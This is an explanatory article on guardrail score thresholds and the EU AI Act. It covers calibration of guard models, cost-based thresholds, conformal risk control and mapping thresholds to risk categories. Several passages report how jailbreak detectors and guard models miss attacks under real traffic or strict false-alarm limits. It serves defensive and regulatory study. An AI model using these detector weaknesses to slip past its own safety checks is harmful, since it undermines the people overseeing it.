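# AI guardrail trust thresholds and the risk categories of the EU AI Act

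## What are guardrail thresholds, and what are the AI Act's risk categories?

A guardrail is a check outside or around an AI model that allows, blocks, changes or escalates the model's inputs, outputs or actions. Many guardrails give each item a score and act when the score crosses a set value, called the threshold. The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sorts AI systems into risk categories, mostly by their intended use, and attaches different duties to each. The EU amended the Act in July 2026.

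Suppose an employer uses an AI assistant to screen CVs. A recruiter asks whether an applicant has the five years of payroll experience that the job requires, and the assistant drafts an answer. Before the recruiter sees it, a guardrail scores how well the CV supports the answer, from 0 to 1. Answers that score at least 0.8 go through. The guardrail holds back the rest, and the recruiter has to read the CV instead. Does the AI Act require a threshold of 0.8, or any threshold?

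The AI Act sets no numerical trust threshold for guardrails. The nearest provision is Article 9(8), which requires high-risk systems to be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their purpose, but gives no values. The amended wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. There also seems to be no official table that matches guardrail scores to the Act's risk categories. Anyone who wants to connect the two has to work out how, which is harder than it looks because "threshold" and "risk" each have more than one meaning here.

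### Three meanings of "threshold"

The score in the example is a trust score, which measures how safe, reliable or permitted an item is. Some guardrails compute a risk score instead, where a higher number means more risk. The operating threshold is the score at which the guardrail changes what it does, here 0.8. A guardrail can have several thresholds. For example, the employer might let answers through above 0.8, drop them below 0.5, and send the rest to a colleague for a decision, which is called escalation. Raising a threshold generally stops more wrong answers, but also more right ones. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the guardrail is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often answers turn out to be right.

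The legislation barely mentions guardrails. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, lists "runtime prompt guardrails" with data cleaning, refusal training and content filters as measures that could stop a system from generating intimate images of people without their consent. Recitals explain a law but do not themselves impose duties, and this one does not mention a score.

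A limit on acceptable risk differs from an operating threshold, which applies to one answer at a time. Article 9(5) requires measures that bring the residual risk of a high-risk system, meaning the risk left after all protective measures, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The operating threshold affects this risk, but stating the threshold does not show that the risk is acceptable. If two employers ran the same assistant at 0.8, one for 40 applications a year and the other for 40,000, the larger employer would probably turn away far more people by mistake. A guardrail that compares answers with CVs would also miss harm from other parts of the system, such as a feature that shows the job advertisement mostly to men.

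The Act does contain a well-defined numerical threshold, but it applies to the amount of computation used to train a model, not to answers or residual risk. Article 51(2) covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers build into many different products. If training such a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations), the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and so belongs to the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models to that class and can change the threshold.

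This compute threshold measures the size of a training run. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Whether the CV assistant is high-risk does not depend on whether the model inside it took more than 10^25 operations to train.

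### The four categories

The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the categories as a pyramid with four levels. The top level, unacceptable risk, consists of the practices that Article 5 prohibits, and the Commission counts nine of them. One is using AI to infer people's emotions at work, so software that judges employees' mood from their faces is illegal unless it is used for medical or safety reasons.

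Article 6 defines the high-risk category, and there are two routes into it. One runs through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. It covers AI systems that are themselves products under those laws, or that serve as safety components of such products, where the product must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party (a procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements). The Commission mentions AI in robot-assisted surgery. The other route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas:

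- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Point 4 of Annex III covers recruitment, including systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications", and the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. The assistant with the 0.8 threshold is therefore high-risk by default, unless an exception in Article 6(3) applies. Its provider will have to run a risk management system, keep logs, manage data quality, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database.

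The next category down is limited risk, which carries transparency duties. Under Article 50, providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.

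The minimal-risk category covers all remaining AI systems, and no article defines it. A spam filter would normally fall here. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, officials preparing the proposal estimated that 85% of AI systems would be in this category and face no requirements. These systems do face almost no requirements, but Article 4 requires providers and deployers of AI systems in every category to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

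The pyramid oversimplifies, mainly by suggesting that each system belongs in exactly one category. Article 50(6) leaves the high-risk duties intact where the transparency duties also apply, so a system can be subject to both. If the CV assistant also chatted with applicants, its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements and make sure applicants knew they were talking to a machine. Anyone who proposes a laxer operating threshold for limited-risk systems than for high-risk ones has to decide how to treat a system that is both.

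Even the name of the limited-risk level is unsettled. The Commission's main page calls it "limited risk" and its FAQ calls it "transparency risk". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) leaves it out and counts three levels, because it says legal scholars have denied that this is a distinct level of risk. The work it cites for this is an earlier paper by Gasiola, which is weak evidence of a consensus. The argument still has some force, because Article 50 depends on whether a system talks to people or generates content, and a system can do either while posing a great deal of risk or almost none.

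### Who decides what a system is for

A system's risk category depends mostly on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use", as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A tool sold for summarising contracts is not a recruitment system, but it comes under Annex III if the company also advertises it in a brochure for shortlisting job applicants. The guardrail's threshold is not part of the definition.

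The provider is the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built the assistant for its own use and ran it under its own name would be both. The distinction matters for thresholds because both parties can set them. A software company might ship the assistant with the threshold at 0.8, and the employer might lower it to 0.6 after recruiters complain that the guardrail withholds too many answers.

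### What the Act means by "risk"

Under Article 3(2), risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Gasiola and colleagues trace this definition to a technical tradition that presupposes calculation. But these are harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it is far from clear how to quantify an injury to human dignity or to the right not to suffer discrimination. Some of the scholars they cite consider the attempt contradictory. Gasiola and colleagues think quantification and rights can be reconciled by weighing severity first and balancing the possible harm against the system's purpose. They also report, however, that no official document, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines, has presented a method for calculating risk.

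A probability is also hard to interpret unless people agree on which event it refers to. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast with a 40 percent chance of rain. For the CV assistant, the event could be that a given answer is wrong, that a given applicant loses an interview because of a wrong answer, or that at least one applicant loses an interview this way in a year. These probabilities could differ enormously for the same system with the same threshold.

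A trust score is therefore much narrower than risk in the Act's sense. At best it estimates how likely one answer is to be sound, and it usually doesn't measure how serious an error would be. An answer that gets an applicant's hobby wrong and one that overlooks a required licence might both score 0.7, though only the second is likely to lose someone a job.

### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems would have begun. The updated main dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

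| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50; start of enforcement for the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibition on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for older content generators |
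| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

The table needs two qualifications. Generators of synthetic content that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had four extra months, which have now ended, to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in machinery, because the amendment moved machinery to another part of Annex I. The Commission must instead add matching safety requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

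More important for the CV assistant, high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explained in recital 39 that the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. A software company that sells its first copy in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design after the requirements take effect without meeting them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Commission's FAQ still gives older dates on this point, which the amended Article 111 overrides.

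The lawmakers gave two main reasons for moving the high-risk dates: many member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act relies on, and harmonised standards were lacking. Harmonised standards are European technical standards. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to one, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. If any official document explains how providers should choose or justify a threshold, it seems most likely to be a harmonised standard.

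Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the delay had only given Brussels more time. Raposo believes that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a reader who thinks it demands too little would object to the delay for other reasons. But the criticism looks fair for the provisions closest to thresholds. The amendment did not change Article 9, so from December 2027 the provider of a CV assistant will face the same undefined standard of acceptable risk it would have faced in August 2026.

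## How is a guardrail threshold set?

The AI Act gives no threshold values, so a guardrail's operator has to get them from somewhere else. The guardrail first scores an item, and someone adjusts the score so that it behaves like a probability, though many systems skip this step. The operator then picks one or more thresholds, and the guardrail allows, escalates or blocks each item depending on where its score falls. If the score is an accurate probability, the operator only has to judge how bad each kind of mistake is and can then calculate the threshold with simple arithmetic. But guardrail scores are seldom accurate probabilities, and a threshold that works on one set of data often works badly on another.

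Most of the research is on guardrails that look for harmful requests and responses, usually by computing a risk score. The same reasoning applies to the CV assistant if we replace "harmful item" with "unsupported answer" and turn the trust score into a risk score by subtracting it from 1.

### Where the score comes from

*C-SafeGen* (2026) sorts guardrails for language models into commercial moderation services, classifiers fine-tuned to detect harmful content, general language models given moderation instructions, and statistical models. The fine-tuned classifiers, or guard models, include Meta's Llama Guard. Most guard models are language models trained to output a verdict on a conversation, such as "safe" or "unsafe".

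The score comes from the logits behind that verdict. Before producing a word, a language model computes a number called a logit for every word that could come next. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual conversion, which raises e to the power of each verdict word's logit and divides the result for "unsafe" by the sum of both results. If "unsafe" has a logit of 3 and "safe" a logit of 1, the risk score is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. This calculation does not ensure that 88% of the items with that score are harmful.

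In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard that hides some words of a text and measures how well a model can fill them in, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. The score is the difference between the two results. Lek and colleagues can convert this score into a probability only by assuming that harmful and harmless items are equally common, which they almost never are in real traffic.

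General-purpose language models can also serve as guardrails. Their confidence score can be computed from the logits, as with guard models, or they can be asked how confident they are. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the two methods on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. For all six models in the main test, stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 10, matched accuracy better than the logit score did. The logit score was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, which matters more for deciding which items to send to a person.

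Some guardrails leave little or no room to adjust a threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that when a language model judges prompts under written instructions and returns only a verdict, each wording of the instructions fixes one combination of missed attacks and false alarms. Across four wordings, detection of one kind of attack ranged from 11%, with false alarms on 1.4% of harmless prompts, to 93%, with false alarms on 18.9%. An operator who wanted a balance between these would have to keep rewriting the instructions. Guards that reason before giving a verdict can have a similar problem. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such guard's scores were 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those values would have changed almost nothing.

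User-trust scores are different because they describe the person asking. Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, proposed a guardrail that gives trusted users access to material it withholds from others. The trust score is a weighted average of two parts:

T = η × AT + (1 − η) × DT

AT reflects credentials that outside bodies have verified, such as a job title, and DT reflects the user's past behaviour. The weight η is 1 when a top-ranked authority vouches for the user and 0 when the authority ranks low or the behaviour score is poor. In its simplest form, DT is (safe interactions + 1) / (all interactions + 2), so eight safe and two unsafe interactions give 9/12, or 0.75. The full formula also gives old interactions less weight, raises the score for consistency and multiplies unsafe interactions by a penalty. With a penalty of 3 and no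 other adjustments, the same user would score 9/16, or 0.56.

Hu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 for hazardous chemical information and at 0.95 for the most dangerous details. In a test on prompts from public datasets, their system gave experts access for 97.5% of sensitive questions in their own field and 0.8% of those outside it. Because the users were synthetic profiles, the test could not measure how often people with a score of 0.8 misuse the information they receive. Both thresholds appear to be the designers' choices. A trust score of 0.8 in this system is therefore hardly comparable to a score of 0.8 in the CV assistant, although both scales run from 0 to 1.

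### Does 0.9 mean 90%?

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They group a guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a guard gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 200 with 65% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 9%.

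Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average was 14.4% for judging users' prompts and 11.4% for judging models' responses. Most of the guards they examined closely were overconfident, giving most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The error also varied widely between datasets, ranging from 9% to 68% on prompts for the first Llama Guard. A guard can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard flags.

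Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guards on seven datasets and found average expected calibration errors (ECE) between 8.8% and 25.8%. Llama Guard 4 had an ECE of 12.7%, worse than Llama Guard 3's 9.5%. The largest version of Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its ECE was 13.8%. Lek and colleagues built the guard with the lowest ECE themselves, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, though less about the overall pattern. Both studies cover guards whose logits can be inspected. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because the scores from those services cannot simply be read as probabilities.

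The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. T is chosen to best fit a set of items with known labels. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. In Hu's Safety-Flag tests, all six general-purpose models were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. A raw score of 0.99 becomes about 0.85 at a temperature of 2.7 and about 0.62 at 9.0. The correction reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

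Temperature scaling does not change the order of the scores or move any score across 0.5, so a guardrail with its threshold at 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. At any other threshold, the correction can change decisions. For example, a guardrail set to block at 0.9 would block an item with a raw score of 0.99 but let it through after either correction. Recalibrating a guardrail therefore requires reconsidering its threshold.

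The correction also depends on the data used to fit it. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, which is a favourable setting. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on one small dataset and applied them to the others. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%, and the error of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard for responses, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) instead describes retraining guards to be robust to rewording. This reduced the error of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on one benchmark, but the larger model's error was still about 23%.

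Good calibration isn't enough either. If 1% of requests are harmful, a guard that gives every request a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Hu found a milder case in OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models in the main ranking but missed 54% of harmful items.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

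Suppose that p is a calibrated score, so that it really is the probability that an item is harmful. Let C_block be the cost of stopping a harmless item and C_miss the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, because blocking is a mistake only if the item is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

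p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. The guardrail should then block even an item that is 98% likely to be harmless, because its 2% chance of being harmful is above the threshold.

One can also use the rule backwards to find out what an existing threshold implies. The CV assistant withholds answers with a trust score below 0.8. If the scores are calibrated, it blocks answers whose probability of error exceeds 0.2, which is the right threshold for someone who thinks a wrong answer is four times as bad as withholding a right one. An employer that lowers the threshold to 0.6 is acting as if a wrong answer were 1.5 times as bad.

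The rule does not specify how much harm each kind of error does, and most of the disagreement is likely to be about that. A recruiter loses a few minutes reading the CV when the assistant withholds a sound answer, but an applicant may lose an interview when it passes on a wrong one. Even if both did the arithmetic correctly, an employer that counted only the harm to itself would probably choose a laxer threshold than one that also counted the harm to the applicant.

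A guardrail can also escalate an item to a human reviewer instead of allowing or blocking it. Suppose a review costs C_review and, unrealistically, the reviewer is always right. Escalation then has the lowest expected cost when p lies between C_review/C_miss and 1 − C_review/C_block. If a false alarm (C_block) costs 1, a miss (C_miss) 99 and a review 0.5, the guardrail should allow items with p below about 0.005, block those above 0.5 and escalate the rest. Adding review therefore raises the blocking threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. The range for escalation is narrower if reviewers make mistakes.

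How much escalation helps depends on whether the guard's doubtful cases are the ones it gets wrong. Hu simulated sending the least confident half of all items to reviewers. The error rate on the remaining half was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 17.3% on all items, and 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, compared with about 32%. Reviewing half of all items would also be a very large workload for any busy service.

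### An example with 100,000 requests a day

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 1% are harmful. Its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones. The right-hand column shows the same guardrail and threshold when only 0.1% of requests are harmful.

| | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
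| Harmful requests caught | 950 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 1,980 | 1,998 |
| All flagged requests | 2,930 | 2,093 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 32% | 4.5% |

A guardrail can correctly classify 95% of harmful requests and 98% of harmless ones, yet most of the requests it flags can still be harmless. If 1 in 100 requests is harmful, about two thirds of those it flags are harmless. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the share rises to more than 95%, because there are far fewer harmful requests to catch and about as many harmless ones to flag by mistake. The guardrail is equally good at telling the two apart in both cases.

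The best score threshold changes too. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, misses account for most of the daily cost in the first case (4,950 units against 1,980 for false alarms), and false alarms account for most of it in the second (1,998 against 495 for misses). Blocking less would therefore be more attractive in the second case. The cost rule still puts the threshold at a 1% probability of harm in both cases, but the score that corresponds to 1% changes.

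Suppose the developers calibrated the guard on a benchmark that was half harmful, as Safety-Flag is. To adjust a score to real traffic, they convert it to odds and multiply by the odds that a random request is harmful. When 1% of requests are harmful, those odds are 1 to 99, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to the 1% real probability at which the guardrail should block. With the same guard and the same costs, the threshold rises to about 0.91 when 0.1% of requests are harmful and falls to about 0.08 when 10% are. These thresholds assume that real traffic differs from the benchmark only in its share of harmful requests.

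The common default of 0.5 is therefore right only by coincidence. Lek and colleagues used it in their comparison partly because the true share of harmful items is often unknown in practice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that F1 for two fine-tuned guards peaked at thresholds near 0.1. In *GuardNet* (2026), one detector's F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.92 when the threshold went up from 0.5 to 0.65. Because one result favors a lower threshold and the other a higher one, there is no obvious replacement for 0.5.

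The choice of guard depends on the same quantities. Based on Hu's error rates, if 1% of items are harmful and misses and false alarms are weighted equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest total weighted error of the six models. It misses more than half of the harmful items but ranks first because it raises few false alarms. If misses are weighted 99 times as heavily as false alarms, its total is more than twice that of the best model, Qwen2.5-32B.

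### Thresholds on new data

Many researchers fix an acceptable rate of false alarms rather than weigh how bad each kind of error is. They run the guard on a set of harmless items and place the threshold so that, say, only 5% of the scores lie above it. This method doesn't require calibrated probabilities, but the harmless items must resemble the ones the guard will process in use.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thresholds set on curated prompts keep their intended false alarm rate on prompts from real users. It covered four jailbreak detectors that examine a language model's internal activity and a simpler one that measures how unusual the text is, on four language models and 12 families of attack. The researchers set the thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, the false alarm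 rate of one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On a second set of real prompts, false alarms exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. With 99,000 harmless requests a day, an operator expecting 4,950 false alarms from MTK would get between about 11,500 and 26,900.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but many attacks then got through. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier figure had depended on more false alarms than intended. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average for any language model.

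Small changes to the threshold can also have drastic effects. MTK detected 11.4% of one family of attacks on Llama-2 at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. A summary measure of how well a detector ranks items would not show this. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly reports that the models with the best overall ranking were not always the best under strict limits on false alarms.

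Other experiments suggest that the change of data, more than any particular detector, is responsible:

- In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for 5% false alarms gave 5.1% and 6.0% on new items from the same benchmark, but 19.5% and 17.4% on another benchmark.
- *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports 27% to 31% instead of 5%. This was a severe test, because the new prompts came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts are meant to provoke needless refusals.
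- In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), transferred thresholds met a 5% target in only two of eight configurations for each of two model families, with average false-alarm rates of about 35% and 34%. Recalibrating on harmless items from the new data restored roughly 5%, but the detectors then caught only 13% and 7% of harmful items.

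The false alarm rate can also fall when the data changes. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance*, one threshold gave 5.0% false alarms on the original data and 1.1% on the new data. A guardrail that flags less than intended may also miss more of the content it should catch. A threshold's error rates depend on both the guardrail and the traffic, so a change in either is a reason to test again.

### Conformal risk control

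Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced the method for any model whose output one can make more or less cautious. For a guardrail it would work as follows:

1. Choose a loss that can never go up when the guardrail becomes stricter. The simplest is 1 for a harmful item that gets through and 0 for one that the guardrail stops.
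2. Choose a limit α for the average loss, such as 5%.
3. Collect n harmful items that the guardrail has not seen, and count the losses at each possible threshold.
4. Choose the laxest threshold at which (total loss + B)/(n + 1) is no more than α, where B is the largest loss a single item can cause.

With 999 harmful items and a limit of 5%, the condition is (misses + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.05, so the operator picks the laxest threshold that misses at most 49 items. The extra 1 counts the next, unseen item as a miss. The probability that the guardrail misses a new harmful item is then at most 5%, even if its scores are badly calibrated. A poor guardrail still meets the limit, but only by blocking many harmless items.

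*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. An operator with an unlucky calibration set can therefore end up above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average was within the limit, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

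The requirement in the first step also rules out some natural goals. Stricter thresholds reduce misses but increase false alarms, so the total cost in the cost rule can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses of this kind the plain method can fail by an arbitrarily large amount. An operator can use it to cap either misses or false alarms, but would have to modify it to cap the sum of their costs.

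The most important assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new case is as likely as any calibration case to appear at any position in the data. Roughly, future cases have to resemble the calibration data. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this may not hold in practice and extends the method to cases where it doesn't. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for a known change in the data. For an unknown change, they give only a looser limit, which grows with the difference between the new case and each calibration case. Because these differences add up across the calibration set, even a slight drift can make the limit too loose to be useful. The assumption suits guardrails poorly, because people who want to get past a guardrail have a reason to send requests unlike those it has already caught.

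Thresholds can still work when the assumption is broken. *CARE* (2026) applies conformal methods to medical summaries, with a limit of 15% on the risk of leaving out important content. When its developers applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, 19 of 20 transfers stayed within the limit and the other reached 15.5%. These results are much better than those for false-alarm budgets, but the risk on the original datasets was well below the limit, and this margin absorbed much of the change. The developers still recommend recalibrating for each new setting.

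According to *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), researchers already use conformal methods to filter doubtful answers, let models abstain and decide when a person should step in. *C-SafeGen* applies them to guardrails on generated text. Risk is harder to control in systems with several stages. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) examines how separate checks can control the overall risk when each stage either accepts an answer or passes it on to the next. If each of three stages wrongly accepts up to 1% of all incoming items, the system could wrongly accept up to 3%, even though every stage meets its own limit.

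## How could a threshold be tied to each risk category?

There are three main ways to tie a guardrail threshold to a risk category:

1. The score decides the category. For example, any system with a risk score above 0.7 would count as high-risk.
2. The category fixes a number. For example, every high-risk system would need a guardrail with a minimum trust score of 0.95.
3. The category fixes legal duties, and the provider derives a threshold for each hazard from them.

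The Act is closest to the design in which providers derive thresholds from duties, although it doesn't tell them how. Companies and researchers already use versions of the other two designs.

### Letting a score decide the category

The best argument for this design is that a list of uses is a crude guide to danger. The Act puts software that shortlists applicants for a weekend job in the same category as software that helps run a power grid. *Taking AI risks seriously* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2023) proposed applying the categories to specific scenarios rather than only to fields of application. It adapted a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that estimates risk from four interacting factors: the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how people respond. For the CV assistant, the hazard might be wrong answers, and the response would include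 the guardrail and the recruiter's own checks.

In *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), the same team added a proportionality test for weighing competing values. They suggested that the method could help implement the Act, judge whether a risk is significant, and build deployers' internal risk management. The method produces a magnitude of risk for a scenario, so an operator would still need another step to turn that magnitude into an operating threshold.

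Some companies already classify their own models by score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5, based on its highest score on any criterion. The score determines the model's internal risk category, and high-risk models get more scrutiny and tighter constraints. The framework also scores individual hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability.

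A company can tie a threshold to each of its risk categories because it writes those categories itself. Legislators wrote the Act's categories, and *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) stresses that not even a harmonised standard determines whether a system is high-risk.

### Fixing one number per category

A rule such as "at least 0.95 for high-risk systems and 0.8 for the rest" would be clear to everyone, and an inspector could check it in minutes, but the same number can mean very different things in two guardrails. Suppose an auditor tests two guardrails on the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items.

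| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum trust score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harmful items missed | 20 (2%) | 300 (30%) |
| Harmless items stopped | 250 (25%) | 10 (1%) |

These figures are invented, but calibration alone could produce a large gap, even if A and B were the same model. In Hu's tests, the least overconfident model needed a temperature of 2.7 to correct its scores. If firm A applied that correction and firm B did not, an item would need a raw score of about 0.9996 to get past A's guardrail but only 0.95 to get past B's. Both firms would comply with the rule, and firm B would have a reason not to calibrate, because overconfident scores let more items through.

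One guardrail can also perform very differently on different kinds of harm. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines a company's AI generator of marketing text. The generator's safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs but let through 34% of misleading claims, in a test with 150 prompts designed to produce statements that were technically true but deceptive.

Even perfectly calibrated trust scores wouldn't justify one threshold for a whole risk category. With such scores, a minimum of 0.95 is right if letting a wrong output through is 19 times as bad as blocking a correct one. The high-risk category covers exam marking, credit scoring and the control of water supplies, and the ratio is very unlikely to be 19 in all of them.

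A legal minimum would also need a definition of trust. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers and found 18 different definitions of trust or trustworthiness. Some were about resisting attacks, others about explaining outputs or giving accurate information. A guardrail could score 0.95 under one definition and badly under another.

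Regulators could try to avoid these problems by requiring a minimum score on a standard set of tests instead of relying on the guardrail's own scores. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) presented an early candidate for such a set in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They translated the Act's requirements into up to 23 benchmarks, converted each result to a score from 0 to 1, and took simple averages. The 12 language models they tested scored between 0.72 and 0.84 overall.

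Guldimann and colleagues did not propose a pass mark, and their results show why one based on the overall score would be risky. They deliberately calculated that score as a simple average because the Act doesn't rank its requirements, but a high score in one area can then hide a dangerous weakness in another. Mistral-7B Instruct scored 0.72 overall despite scoring only 0.40 for technical robustness and safety. Its 0.99 for privacy offset much of that low score, but every model scored at least 0.99 there, partly because the test for memorised personal data couldn't detect any in any of them. All 12 models would have met a pass mark of 0.7.

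COMPL-AI also left out much of what matters for a guardrail threshold. It tested models without the guardrails and other software around them, and did not assign systems to risk categories. It had no tests for human oversight because Guldimann and colleagues thought that principle imposed no technical requirements on the model itself. The models it tested are now badly out of date.

*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) is also cautious about single numbers. It calculates confidence intervals for a composite score and applies the method to credit scoring and to an AI agent that makes a series of decisions. The uncertainty depends partly on how the score's components correlate, and the results vary with the machine learning model and the rule for combining the components. If a system scored 0.96 with an interval from 0.93 to 0.99, a regulator would have to decide whether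 it had met a minimum of 0.95.

### When a uniform default helps

Many of these objections are weaker inside one firm. If the firm uses the same guardrail and test data for several similar products, a score of 0.95 will mean roughly the same thing in each. A default threshold also protects a new product before anyone has analysed its hazards, and auditors can easily list every product with a lower threshold and ask who approved the exception.

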